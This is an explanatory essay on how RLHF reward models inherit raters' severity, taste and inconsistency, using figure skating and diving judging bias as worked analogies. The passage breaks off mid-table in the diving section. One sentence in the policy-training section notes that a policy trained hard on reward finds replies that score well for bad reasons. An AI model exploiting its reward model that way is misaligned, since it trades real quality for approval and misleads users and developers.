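# Reward models that learn the quirks of a small pool of raters

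## How a reward model learns from raters, and three ways in which raters differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply to an arbitrary question, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. Developers therefore collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, its score for the reply. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

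The reward model's score stands in for human approval, so it matters whose approval the model learned from. The people whose choices train the model are called raters. If a few raters made most of the choices and happen to like bullet points, the model may give high scores to bullet points on every subject.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate examples of good replies. They then fit a reward model to raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Today these steps are one part of post-training, the longer process of turning a model that has only learned to continue text into a usable assistant.

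### Collecting the labels

A preference label records which of two replies to the same prompt a rater chose. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an early Anthropic interface in which the rater held a conversation with the model and compared two possible replies on an eight-step scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other. For training, the developers kept only which reply the rater preferred, not how strongly, which is common practice. Labels are also purely relative, because a rater who sees two wrong replies still picks the less bad one.

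Most of this work goes through specialist vendors with professional workforces. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and puts the price of a small one at around half a million dollars. The buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases, but these cannot settle everything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity among the things that shape a label, and warns that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Some raters are AI systems, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models.

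Outsiders can check very little of this. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The data that researchers do have usually includes the prompt, the two replies and the rater's choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that it may also include an identifier for the rater, "but not reliably".

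### Turning labels into scores

The standard recipe for turning choices into scores dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons. Every item has a hidden strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other. For replies A and B with scores r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

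The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. The formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. For each label, the training program computes the scores of both replies and then a loss, a measure of how badly the scores predicted the choice:

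loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the reply the rater preferred and y⁻ the other one. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred reply one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the labels. If 73 of 100 labels for the same pair favour A, the loss for that pair is lowest when A leads by about one point, because a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that a rater prefers A.

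This loss has no term for who gave the label. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a paper on correcting for differences between raters, points out that the standard objective drops the annotator index. A thousand labels from one person count as much as one label each from a thousand people, which becomes a problem when a few raters provide most of the labels.

The omission also hides disagreement between raters. In the example of the 73 labels, every rater might have been unsure, with about a three-in-four chance of choosing A, or 73 raters might have been sure of A and 27 just as sure of B. The fitted scores would be the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of rater a mixed pool contains. Identifying them would require raters to rank three or more replies at a time.

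The formula settles disagreements between raters without making the rule explicit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning, when it has no information about who gave which label, combines raters by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under that rule, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. This may be a reasonable way to run a vote, but few developers would say they had chosen it. Suppose six raters rank three replies A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. If everyone labels every pair, A wins 12 comparisons, B wins 14 and C wins 4. B gets the highest score, although six of the ten raters prefer A to B, because the other four put A last.

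### Training the policy on the scores

With the reward model fitted, the raters drop out of the process. The policy writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the usual form the program maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for replies like the ones raters saw. A policy trained hard to maximize reward will find replies that score well for bad reasons, and the same process can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit of the policy.

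### Severity, taste and inconsistency

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about doctors, judges and inspectors, provides useful vocabulary for disagreement between raters. It defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case and divides it into three kinds. Sibony and Sunstein explain the division with criminal sentencing in their summary for the Next Big Idea Club. In one study, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years on average.

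Part of such a gap arises because one judge is consistently tougher than another. The book's term for this is level noise. For raters, a plainer word is severity, a steady tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do.

Two judges with the same average sentence can still disagree about which defendants deserve the longest sentences. A generally tough judge may be lenient on certain offences, and a mild one may be harsh when the victim was especially vulnerable. This disagreement, called pattern noise, is the largest of the three kinds of noise in many settings. Sibony and Sunstein trace it to individuals' values, preferences and tastes. The corresponding term for raters is taste, a steady tendency to favour certain kinds of item, such as long replies or skaters from one's own country.

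The remainder is occasion noise. The same judge gives a different sentence for the same file on a bad day. In a rater, this is inconsistency, which means the same person judges the same item differently on two occasions.

Put together, a score breaks down like this:

score = quality + severity + taste + inconsistency

The severity term is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a harsh one. Taste depends on the combination of rater and item, and inconsistency changes from one occasion to the next. No outside instrument measures how good a chatbot's reply is, so in practice quality means the average score that all raters in the relevant population would give. If nearly everyone overrates long replies, that error becomes part of "quality", and comparing raters won't reveal it. Kahneman and his co-authors call this kind of shared error bias and distinguish it from noise.

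The same breakdown applies to AI raters. A language model that picks its words partly at random can grade the same input differently each time, so it is an exception to Sibony and Sunstein's description of algorithms as free of noise. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), three small open models each graded 2,000 translations five times. All three models' grades varied from run to run, and Llama-3.1-8B's varied nearly five times as much as Qwen-2.5-7B's. Taking a majority vote over the five runs reduced the variation for two of the three. Much as with people, the choice of rater and the random variation in that rater's grades are separate sources of error.

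### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose reply A is written as prose and has a quality of 70 out of 100, and reply B is written as a list and has a quality of 60. Three raters score both replies, and we assume for now that their inconsistency is zero.

| Rater | Severity | Taste for lists | Score of A | Score of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | +10 | 0 | 80 | 70 | A |
| Harsh | −10 | 0 | 60 | 50 | A |
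| Fond of lists | 0 | +15 | 70 | 75 | B |

The lenient and the harsh rater are 20 points apart on each reply and give the same label. The algebra is short. One rater's score for A minus the same rater's score for B is

(quality of A − quality of B) + (taste for A − taste for B) + (inconsistency on A − inconsistency on B)

Severity appeared once in each score with the same value, so it has gone.

British studies of exam standards began using paired comparisons, which rely on this result, in the 1990s. Before then, to check whether different exam boards set the same standard, senior examiners judged whether a script from another board was above or below the grade boundary. That worked only if all the examiners had the same boundary in mind. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, gives the derivation, which goes back to David Andrich in 1978, and stresses that the design of the task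 removes severity before any statistical analysis.

Taste remains after the subtraction. The third rater in the table has no severity and still reverses the label. If the three raters provide equal numbers of labels, A wins two labels in three and the fitted reward model scores it 0.7 points above B. If the rater who likes lists provides three quarters of the labels, B leads by 1.1 points. A reward model also has to score text that no rater saw, so whatever feature of lists helped it predict these labels will also raise scores on other prompts.

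In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare geography essays in pairs. They say that the bias of individual judges is unimportant as long as the judges work from shared criteria. Bramley also requires shared criteria and describes a way to check for them. After fitting the scores, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability from the actual result of each comparison, then adds up the differences for each judge. A judge with many large differences probably has a different idea of what makes a script good. Reward-model training computes the same difference for every label and uses it to adjust the model, but nobody can add up the differences by rater without knowing which rater gave each label.

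Inconsistency also carries over into the reward model, but it does less harm when it is random. A tired rater flips some labels one way and some the other, and over many labels the flips mostly narrow the gap in reward between two replies without changing which one scores higher. Lapses that favour the same kind of reply do more harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters who spend long hours on distressing material and may come to favour replies that offer instant reassurance. In their example, a fifth of the labels come from such raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one kind of reply. The pooled preference then moves from 50% to 53% and the gap in reward shifts by 0.12, however many labels the developer buys. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured such an effect among people who label preference data.

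### When severity comes back

The cancelling depends on one rater judging both replies and having to pick a winner. Several common ways of collecting feedback break that condition.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the clearest case, because users see one reply and compare it with their own standard. If that standard is 65, a user who scores like the harsh rater in the table rejects both replies and one who scores like the lenient rater approves both, which is the same flaw the old exam procedure had.

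Severity also matters again when raters give numerical ratings, particularly if developers turn those ratings into preference pairs. Lambert describes a simple method of pairing the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a lower-rated one. This is harmless if one rater scored both. But suppose the harsh rater scored only A, at 60, and the lenient rater scored only B, at 70. The pair then enters the data with B as the winner, although both raters think A is better. Developers can avoid this error by first estimating each rater's severity from items that several raters scored, a technique that diving results illustrate well.

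Raters also differ in how much of a scale they use. One spreads ratings from 5 to 95 and another keeps them between 60 and 80. Raj models each rater's ratings as a multiple of the reward model's score plus a constant, and fits both numbers separately for each rater. On PRISM, a public collection of conversations that people rated from 0 to 100, this correction made predicted ratings more accurate but did not change the share of correctly predicted winners. This is expected, because stretching or shifting a scale does not change the order of two items on it.

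Allowing ties brings back differences between raters, because some people call two replies equal when the gap is small and others almost never do. Bramley reports that the British studies did not allow ties for this reason, and that organisers told examiners to toss a coin if they could not decide. An eight-step scale has no midpoint, so raters must choose one reply, but a five-step scale allows ties, as does Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' replies.

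### How much of a score belongs to the item

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is a common measure of how well a group of raters agree. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of grant applications, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) explain that at an ICC of 0.75, which they give as the usual threshold for good reliability, 75% of the variance in ratings comes from the applications. The other 25% comes from who the reviewers were and from circumstances such as the order of reading.

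The ICC is easy to compute from the four parts of a score. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent parts add up. Suppose that across a set of replies, quality has a variance of 100, severity 25, taste 50 and inconsistency 25. The total is 200, so the ICC is 100 / 200 = 0.5. This is also the expected correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen raters. Correcting for every rater's severity lowers the total to 175 and raises the ICC to 0.57. Some versions of the ICC leave severity out from the start, so two published figures are not always comparable.

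The ICC depends on the items as much as on the raters. Suppose the same raters score replies that are all decent, so that the variance of quality is 25 instead of 100. The total variance is now 125 and the ICC drops to 0.2, although the raters are no worse at judging. Hesselberg and colleagues raise this problem for grant applications and therefore use a different measure of disagreement in their main analysis. The problem is also significant for preference data, because developers prefer to collect labels on replies from the model they are training, and two replies from one model to the same prompt are often very alike. In such pairs, taste and inconsistency may decide the label more often than quality does.

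A researcher cannot tell from one ICC which of the unwanted parts is responsible. Separating them requires several raters on the same item, a record of who gave each rating, and ideally some items that the same rater scores again without being told. Preference datasets seldom have all of this. Judged competitions often have more of it, because many judges score the same performance, the organisers record who gave which mark, and sometimes a random draw fixes the order. Researchers can use figure skating to measure judges' preference for compatriots, diving to separate that preference from severity, and song contests to isolate the effect of order. They can measure inconsistency at wine shows that pour the same bottle more than once, and use grant panels to estimate how many opinions a dependable average requires.

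## Figure skating: judges who favour their own country

In figure skating, a panel of judges from different countries marks each performance, and often one of them shares the skater's nationality. This makes the sport useful for studying judges' taste, because researchers know in advance which preference to expect. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, has also tried several corrections since 2002, and researchers can use its records to estimate how well they worked. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reports that the ISU's rules explicitly acknowledge national bias.

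### How a compatriot on the panel helps a skater

The economist Eric Zitzewitz published two studies of this favouritism. The first, *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), covers 16 skating events from the 2000–01 and 2001–02 seasons. Zitzewitz compared judges' rankings of the same performance and found that judges ranked their compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did. The standard deviation here measures how far judges' rankings of one performance typically fall from their average, so the preference is nearly half the size of an ordinary disagreement. A preference that large can be detected reliably from as few as 20 to 25 performances.

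Zitzewitz also found that the other judges on the panel gave the same skater higher marks at events where a compatriot of the skater was judging than at events where none was. These other judges accounted for 70 to 75% of the total gain in the skater's average mark, and the compatriot accounted for the rest.

Zitzewitz estimates that the compatriot's mark rises about three times as much as each colleague's, but the colleagues add more in total because there are more of them. Suppose the compatriot on an eight-judge panel adds 0.3 points and the seven colleagues add 0.1 each. Together they add 1.0 points, 0.7 of it from the colleagues, which raises the average mark by 0.125. A researcher who only compared the compatriot with the colleagues would find a gap of 0.2 points and conclude that the average rose by 0.025, a fifth of the true rise.

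Zitzewitz interprets the colleagues' generosity as vote trading, in which a judge supports another country's skater and expects support in return. Such a deal allegedly decided the pairs event at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, where five judges placed a Russian pair first although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said that her federation had pressed her to support the Russians in exchange for a vote for French ice dancers, but later withdrew the statement. Zitzewitz left that event out of his data and tried every way of sorting the ten main skating countries into two blocs. The best fit still had France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in one bloc and Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in the other, with China and Japan in neither.

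In Zitzewitz's second study, the marks that judges control were 0.39 points higher when a compatriot sat on the skater's own panel, and 0.09 points higher when a compatriot judged a different discipline at the same event. Judges who expect a colleague to mark a compatriot high might raise their own marks to avoid standing out, without any deal, but this would not explain the 0.09-point gain.

### Measuring the bias without knowing who gave which mark

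After the 2002 scandal the ISU stopped publishing which judge had given which mark, so outsiders could no longer compare the compatriot with the colleagues. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012), a working paper, Zitzewitz therefore estimated the total effect of having a compatriot on the panel. For this he needed only the panel's average mark and the judges' countries. The regression is

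score = b · compatriot + skater effect + round effect + error

The variable "compatriot" is 1 if the skater's country has a judge on the panel and 0 otherwise. The skater effect is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each skater that absorbs how good that skater usually is. The round effect does the same for each round of a competition and absorbs how generous the panel was to everyone. b then measures how much better a skater does, relative to the rest of the field, when a compatriot is judging. Zitzewitz also controlled for competing at home or nearby, because host countries are more likely to have a judge on the panel and skaters may perform better there. This lowered the estimates by only about a tenth.

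He ran the regression on three samples. The first dates from before the scandal, when judges gave two marks of up to 6.0 each. The second uses the same marking system, but the judges are anonymous. In the third, the judges are still anonymous but use a new, more detailed scoring code. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

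| Sample | Events | Performances | Judges per performance | Gain from a compatriot, in points | Gain as a share of the spread between skaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named judges, 6.0 marks (2000–02) | 16 | 2,976 | 8.4 | 0.053 (0.043) | 4.3% |
| Anonymous judges, 6.0 marks (2002–04) | 23 | 3,678 | 11.1 | 0.064 (0.035) | 5.2% |
| Anonymous judges, new code (2003–09) | 107 | 15,159 | 10.2 | 0.612 (0.215) | 5.1% |

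The last column divides each gain by the standard deviation of scores among skaters in the same round, so the rows can be compared. The point gains in the first two rows can't be compared directly with those in the third, where the average score was 59.

The new code also made it possible to check whether skaters perform better in front of a compatriot judge. If they did, they should also fall less often or complete harder programmes. Part of a skater's score now came from a formula, in which each jump or spin has a base value and a fall brings a fixed deduction. A compatriot on the panel had no detectable effect on base values (0.02 points, standard error 0.12) or deductions (less than 0.01, standard error 0.02). The effect appeared only in marks that judges choose themselves, at 0.16 points (0.07) in the grades for how well the skater executed each element and 0.30 (0.06) in the marks for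 the overall quality of the programme.

Zitzewitz cannot tell from these results which panel is right. Judges may overrate their compatriots, or they may offset the unfairness that skaters face when their country has no judge on the panel. Judges may also sincerely prefer the style of skating they grew up with. He doubts that this explains much, because the effect is nearly as large for execution grades, which concern technical matters such as the edge of the skate, as for marks that leave room for artistic opinion. Whatever the cause, skaters' scores depend on which countries have judges on the panel.

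### Median ranks and trimmed means

Until 2002, each judge's marks served only to rank the skaters. A skater's placing depended on the median of the judges' ranks until 1998, when a closely related rule that compared skaters two at a time replaced it. A skater whom five of nine judges ranked first won, even if the other four ranked that skater last. One or two partial judges therefore had little influence, but five who agreed beforehand could decide the result. In 2006 Zitzewitz argued that the sport was discarding too much information and that extreme trimming might make vote trading easier to arrange.

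With the new code, the ISU switched to a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Suppose nine honest judges give a skater 8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75 and 8.75. Now suppose one of the judges who gave 8.50 instead gives 9.50 to help a compatriot. The table shows the effect of this change and of two variations.

| Marks | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
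|---|---|---|---|
| All nine honest | 8.44 | 8.46 | 8.50 |
| One 8.50 becomes 9.50 | 8.56 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| One 8.50 becomes 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| Two 8.50s become 9.50 | 8.67 | 8.64 | 8.50 |

The single biased mark moves the plain mean by 0.11 and the trimmed mean by 0.04. Trimming removes the 9.50, but keeps an 8.75 that it would otherwise have removed. A biased judge who gives only 8.75 therefore gains exactly as much as one who gives 9.50. This is slightly more than an 8.75 would gain under a plain mean, because each remaining mark counts for a seventh of the average instead of a ninth. Trimming also does little against two judges who act together, who move the trimmed mean by 0.18 and the plain mean by 0.22. This is a serious limitation if most of the compatriot effect comes from colleagues, as Zitzewitz estimates.

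Trimming could still help if it discouraged judges from giving biased marks. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, tested this in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow and each judge gives a mark from 0 to 100. Until 2018, the score was the plain mean of five judges' marks. From the 2018–19 season, the International Ski Federation used six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest marks. The study covers 29,383 marks as they stood before any trimming, so a smaller bias would mean that judges had changed their behaviour.

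Before trimming was introduced, judges gave competitors from their own country 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125, which is not distinguishable from zero. Before trimming, judges also gave their compatriots the highest mark on the panel in 28% of runs, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge on a panel of five. With trimming, they did so in 19% of runs for men and 21% for women, compared with an expected 17% on a panel of six.

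These figures are encouraging but not conclusive. The fall of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.17, so it may be due to chance. The clearest result, a fall from 0.64 to 0.11 in men's finals, comes from one of ten subgroups. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the larger panels could account for a reduction of at most 20%, much less than the 66% they found. However, a season after the switch to trimming, the federation introduced an automatic alert for marks far from the others, which could discourage favouritism by itself.

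### Random dropping and anonymity

Along with the trimmed mean, the ISU introduced a random draw. On a panel of twelve, it discarded three judges' marks before the other nine were trimmed. The ISU argued that a coalition would now need more members to be certain of a result. But the draw does not reduce a biased judge's average influence. With a plain mean, the judge has a three-in-four chance of counting for a ninth of the score, which averages to the same twelfth as without the draw. The draw also adds a random error to the score, with a standard deviation about one sixth of that among the judges' marks.

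That error can decide medals. Zitzewitz cites the statistician John Emerson, who showed that the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places without the draw. In 2010 the ISU began shuffling the columns of its published marks, making such cases harder to find. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, Zitzewitz (2014) sees no other plausible purpose for the shuffling.

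The case for anonymity was better. When the ISU permanently adopted the new code in 2004, Sportcal reported that the ISU would keep judges' names separate from their marks at senior events to reduce the risk of outside influence. Judges who had promised a vote could also break the promise in secret, which makes such promises worth less. But only the ISU can now identify a partial judge, whereas journalists, fans and researchers once could too.

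Zitzewitz estimated that the compatriot effect rose by about 20% under anonymity, from 0.053 to 0.064 points. If one treats the two samples as independent, the difference of 0.011 has a standard error of about 0.055, five times its size, so anonymity could have greatly increased or reduced the effect. The working paper reports that the increase is not statistically significant, but the 2014 article gives the 20% without that caveat and uses it to argue for transparency. It is safer to conclude that anonymity brought no visible benefit and made bias much harder to study.

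In 2014 the ISU's members voted 30 to 24 in favour of ending judges' anonymity, short of the two-thirds majority that the rules required, according to Smith. KSL's *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* reports that they ended it in June 2016 over the objections of the outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, who feared that collusion would return. The vote took place at a congress in Dubrovnik that closed on 10 June (ISU, 2016). Zitzewitz's data stop in 2009, so we cannot tell from them whether judges became less partial once the public could see their marks again.

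### A more detailed scoring code

The new code moved some decisions from the judges to a separate technical panel, which identifies each element and confirms its base value. The judges grade only how well the skater performed each element and the overall quality of the programme. About half of the variation in total scores came from base values and deductions, which individual judges do not control.

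This did not halve the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, though one would expect it to (last column of the table of samples). Judges favoured compatriots at least as strongly as before in the marks they still controlled. The compatriot effect was 2.8% of the spread between skaters in the old technical mark and 6.0% in the new execution grades. It was 5.7% in the old artistic mark and 6.2% in the new quality marks. The formula did protect the part of the score that it covered. Zitzewitz also found no sign that the nationality of the official who led the technical panel affected base values or deductions.

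The effect was largest in ice dance, where a compatriot judge was worth 0.82 points (standard error 0.24). Ice dancers do fewer jumps than other skaters, so more of the result depends on the judges' opinions. Zitzewitz found no measurable advantage in men's events.

### Who picks the judges

The ISU also discussed choosing the judges itself but apparently did not adopt the idea. Under the system Zitzewitz described in 2012, the organisers of an event decide which countries supply judges, and each country's skating federation picks the person. The 2026 Olympics seem to have used a similar system. A thread on the fan forum Golden Skate, *2026 Olympic Games Participation and Judges*, links to a draw of countries for the panels and gives 4 October 2025 as the deadline for naming the judges. Some judges have run a federation themselves. Hersh reported in *Feckless ISU members vote to keep allowing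 indefensible judging conflict of interest* (2018) that ISU members had removed from their agenda a proposal to bar federation presidents from judging major events.

In ski jumping, the international federation chooses the Olympic judges, while in figure skating the national federations do. Zitzewitz compared the two sports in 2006 and found that the ski federation tended to pick judges who had shown the least bias, while the skating federations tended to pick those who had shown the most. Judges in both sports seem to have responded to these preferences. Ski-jumping judges were less biased at minor competitions than at major ones, perhaps to protect their chance of an Olympic place, while skating judges were more biased at minor competitions. The two sports differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the selection method caused the difference, but the pattern is consistent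 with the judges' career incentives.

Zitzewitz also found that ski-jumping judges compensated for one another's bias. A jumper with a compatriot on the panel got a higher mark from that judge and slightly lower marks from the other four, which left the jumper no better off. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, analysed marks from the 2010–11 to 2016–17 seasons. They confirmed that judges favour compatriots and found that this bias was stronger among judges from more corrupt countries. But the other judges' marks did not differ significantly when a jumper had a compatriot on the panel.

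The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A Science Norway article on the later study puts Russian judges' preference at 0.22 points, while marks for one jump typically vary by 0.3. Four colleagues could cancel 0.22 points in a plain average by each taking off only about 0.055, which is easy to miss among ordinary disagreements. Judges may also have behaved differently in the later seasons. The later study still gives organisers no reason to rely on colleagues to offset a biased judge's marks.

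### The 2026 Olympic ice dance final

In February 2026, nearly ten years after the ISU voted to end anonymity, one judge's marks led to a dispute over the ice dance result at the Winter Olympics in Milan. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won with 225.82 points, 1.43 more than the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates, who scored 224.39. The French couple led by 0.46 after the rhythm dance, the first of the two parts, according to CBS News' *Madison Chock and Evan Bates claim silver at 2026 Winter Olympics* (2026). NBC Olympics attributes that lead to the technical panel, which lowered the level of one American element. In the free dance, the French scored 135.64 and the Americans 134.67, a difference of 0.97, which CBS misstates as 0.94.

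The French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, scored the French couple nearly eight points higher than the Americans in the free dance, Newsday (2026) reports. The official mark sheet, ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), lists every mark under a judge's number, so anyone can recalculate how each judge scored the two couples. Only Judge 1's scores fit the report, with 137.45 for the French and 129.74 for the Americans.

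| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French lead in points | +7.7 | −0.7 | +4.3 | 0.0 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −1.4 | −3.7 | +3.3 |

Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans, as the Daily Herald's *French duo Beaudry and Cizeron beat US stars Chock and Bates* reports, though Judge 4's margin was tiny. The article adds that the other three judges who favoured the French did so by a slim margin, but the marks of Judges 3 and 9 do not fit that description. Judges 5 and 8 favoured the Americans most. A post in another Golden Skate thread, *2026 Olympics* (2026), says the two judges with the widest American leads were the American and the Chinese judge. If so, the American judge also favoured skaters from their own country, by about four points. A fan forum is weak evidence for this, and the mark sheet identifies the judges only by number.

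Trimming did not soften the effect of Judge 1's marks. Averaging the nine judges' leads without trimming puts the French ahead by 0.7 points, less than their official lead of 0.97. The ISU trims the marks for each element and each aspect of quality separately, which makes 24 sets of marks for the two couples. Judge 1 gave the sole highest or lowest mark in only one of them. For the French couple's presentation, for example, four judges gave the maximum of 10.00, and trimming removed only one of those marks. A judge who leans slightly the same way on every item can have a large effect on the total without giving any mark that looks extreme.

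Much of the lead came from low marks for the French couple's rivals. Judge 1 scored the French 1.8 points above their official result, but the Americans 4.9 below theirs and the Canadian bronze medallists about five below. Some of these low marks may reflect general severity, which would have to be estimated from the judge's marks for skaters from other countries. Only two of the 20 couples in the final were French, too few to establish a general preference for compatriots. Newsday reports that at a competition in December, Dabouis had placed the French only narrowly behind the Americans despite two deductions, one for a fall.

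Newsday also writes that the Americans would have won without her score. Removing Judge 1 from the free dance alone would put them ahead there by about 0.1 points, too little to make up the 0.46 they had lost in the rhythm dance. The claim can be true only if one also removes her rhythm dance marks, which Newsday says favoured the French by a wide margin as well.

The ISU defended the result, saying that a range of scores within a panel is normal, that it has several mechanisms to mitigate such differences, and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". Later in the year it changed how it oversees officials. The subjects of its congress in June included data-driven analysis of judging performance and vision technology to assist officials, according to the ISU (2026). In July it appointed Emilie Billow as its first Head of Officials for figure skating, responsible for officials' education,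 evaluation and performance management. In October Billow described plans for education, accountability and technology in an interview with Kellar (2026), *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency*. These changes would bring skating closer to ski jumping if the evaluations helped decide who judges the next Olympics.

### The same corrections in a labelling team

Raters who compare chatbot replies have no skaters to protect and usually little to gain from trading votes, so the larger part of the compatriot effect may have no equivalent in preference data. The other part, an individual rater's consistent taste, also occurs in preference data, and most of the corrections have equivalents there.

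A team can use a trimmed mean or a median only if several raters score each item. When raters choose between two replies, there are no extreme marks to remove, and the nearest equivalent is a majority vote. Suppose three raters compare a prose reply with a list, and each has a 70% chance of preferring the prose. The prose wins the vote 78% of the time. If a rater who always picks the list replaces one of them, the prose wins only when both of the others choose it, which happens 49% of the time. The share of labels for the prose falls less, from 70% to 47%, so this rater has slightly more influence on a majority vote than on a simple count of labels. Majority votes protect well against a single biased rater when the others are nearly certain to prefer the same reply, but poorly when the two replies are close.

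Discarding labels at random would waste money and leave the average bias unchanged. It is more useful to assign prompts to raters at random. Otherwise one rater may label most of the medical questions, for example, and the reward model may learn that rater's taste as the standard for medical answers.

The scoring code suggests that a team should use programs to check whatever they can, such as whether code runs or a reply keeps to a length limit. This leaves raters less to decide, but the skating results give no reason to think that they will be more impartial about what remains. A team that writes detailed instructions therefore still needs to measure its raters' taste.

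Measuring a rater's bias requires a record of who gave each label. Without one, a team is like a skating fan between 2002 and 2016, who could not tell which judge gave which score. A random code can replace the rater's name, as long as each rater keeps the same code throughout. If a vendor will not supply even that, the team can still ask which raters worked on each batch and use Zitzewitz's method for anonymous panels. The team would compare how often lists win in batches with and without a particular rater, after allowing for differences between the prompts. This needs much more data, and it cannot separate the rater's own labels from any influence on colleagues.

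Who selects the raters may matter more than any formula for combining their labels. Skating judges depend on a national federation for their next appointment, and raters often depend on a vendor in the same way. If the vendor gives more work to people who agree with its own quality checkers, the pool will gradually come to share the checkers' taste, and everyone's agreement scores will be high. A developer can choose the raters itself, as the international federation chooses judges in ski jumping, by keeping its own record of each rater's labels across projects and using it to decide who works on the next one. It should select against a specific fault, as the ski federation appears to do with favouritism towards compatriots, because removing everyone who often disagrees with the majority would also remove the raters who notice what the others miss.

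## Diving at the 2000 Olympics: telling a harsh judge from a partial one

A judge who gives a compatriot a high mark may be partial, or may simply give everyone high marks. To tell which, we need that judge's marks for other athletes and other judges' marks for the same performance. The diving records from the 2000 Sydney Olympics include both. Seven judges independently marked each dive from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, and the records show which judge gave each of the 10,787 marks for 1,541 dives.

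Emerson, Seltzer and Lin (2009), in *Assessing Judging Bias*, used these marks to look for favouritism. According to Braeunig, they allowed for each judge's severity in their regression and still found that judges favoured divers from their own country. Of the 34 studies of such favouritism in Braeunig's review, 17 did not allow for severity.

### Comparing a judge with the panel

A judge's average mark is a poor measure of severity because judges see different dives. At Sydney the average mark was 6.3 in the preliminary rounds and 7.8 in the semi-finals, where the divers were better and the dives easier. A judge who worked mostly in the semi-finals would look lenient. Subtracting the panel's average for each dive from the judge's mark removes the effect of the dive's quality and gives the judge's discrepancy on that dive.

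The additive model behind this calculation is the earlier breakdown of a score, with favouritism towards compatriots as the only taste it measures:

m_ij = q_i + s_j + f_j · c_ij + e_ij

Here m_ij is judge j's mark for dive i, q_i is the quality of the dive and s_j is the judge's severity, again positive for a lenient judge. The variable c_ij is 1 if judge and diver come from the same country and 0 otherwise, so f_j measures favouritism. The last term, e_ij, is everything else, including inconsistency and any other tastes the judge has.

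Suppose three judges mark four dives, and dives 2 and 4 are equally good. Judge B takes a point off every dive. Judge C adds 1.5 points to dive 4, whose diver is a compatriot.

| Dive | A's mark | B's mark | C's mark | Average | A's discrepancy | B's discrepancy | C's discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
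| 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
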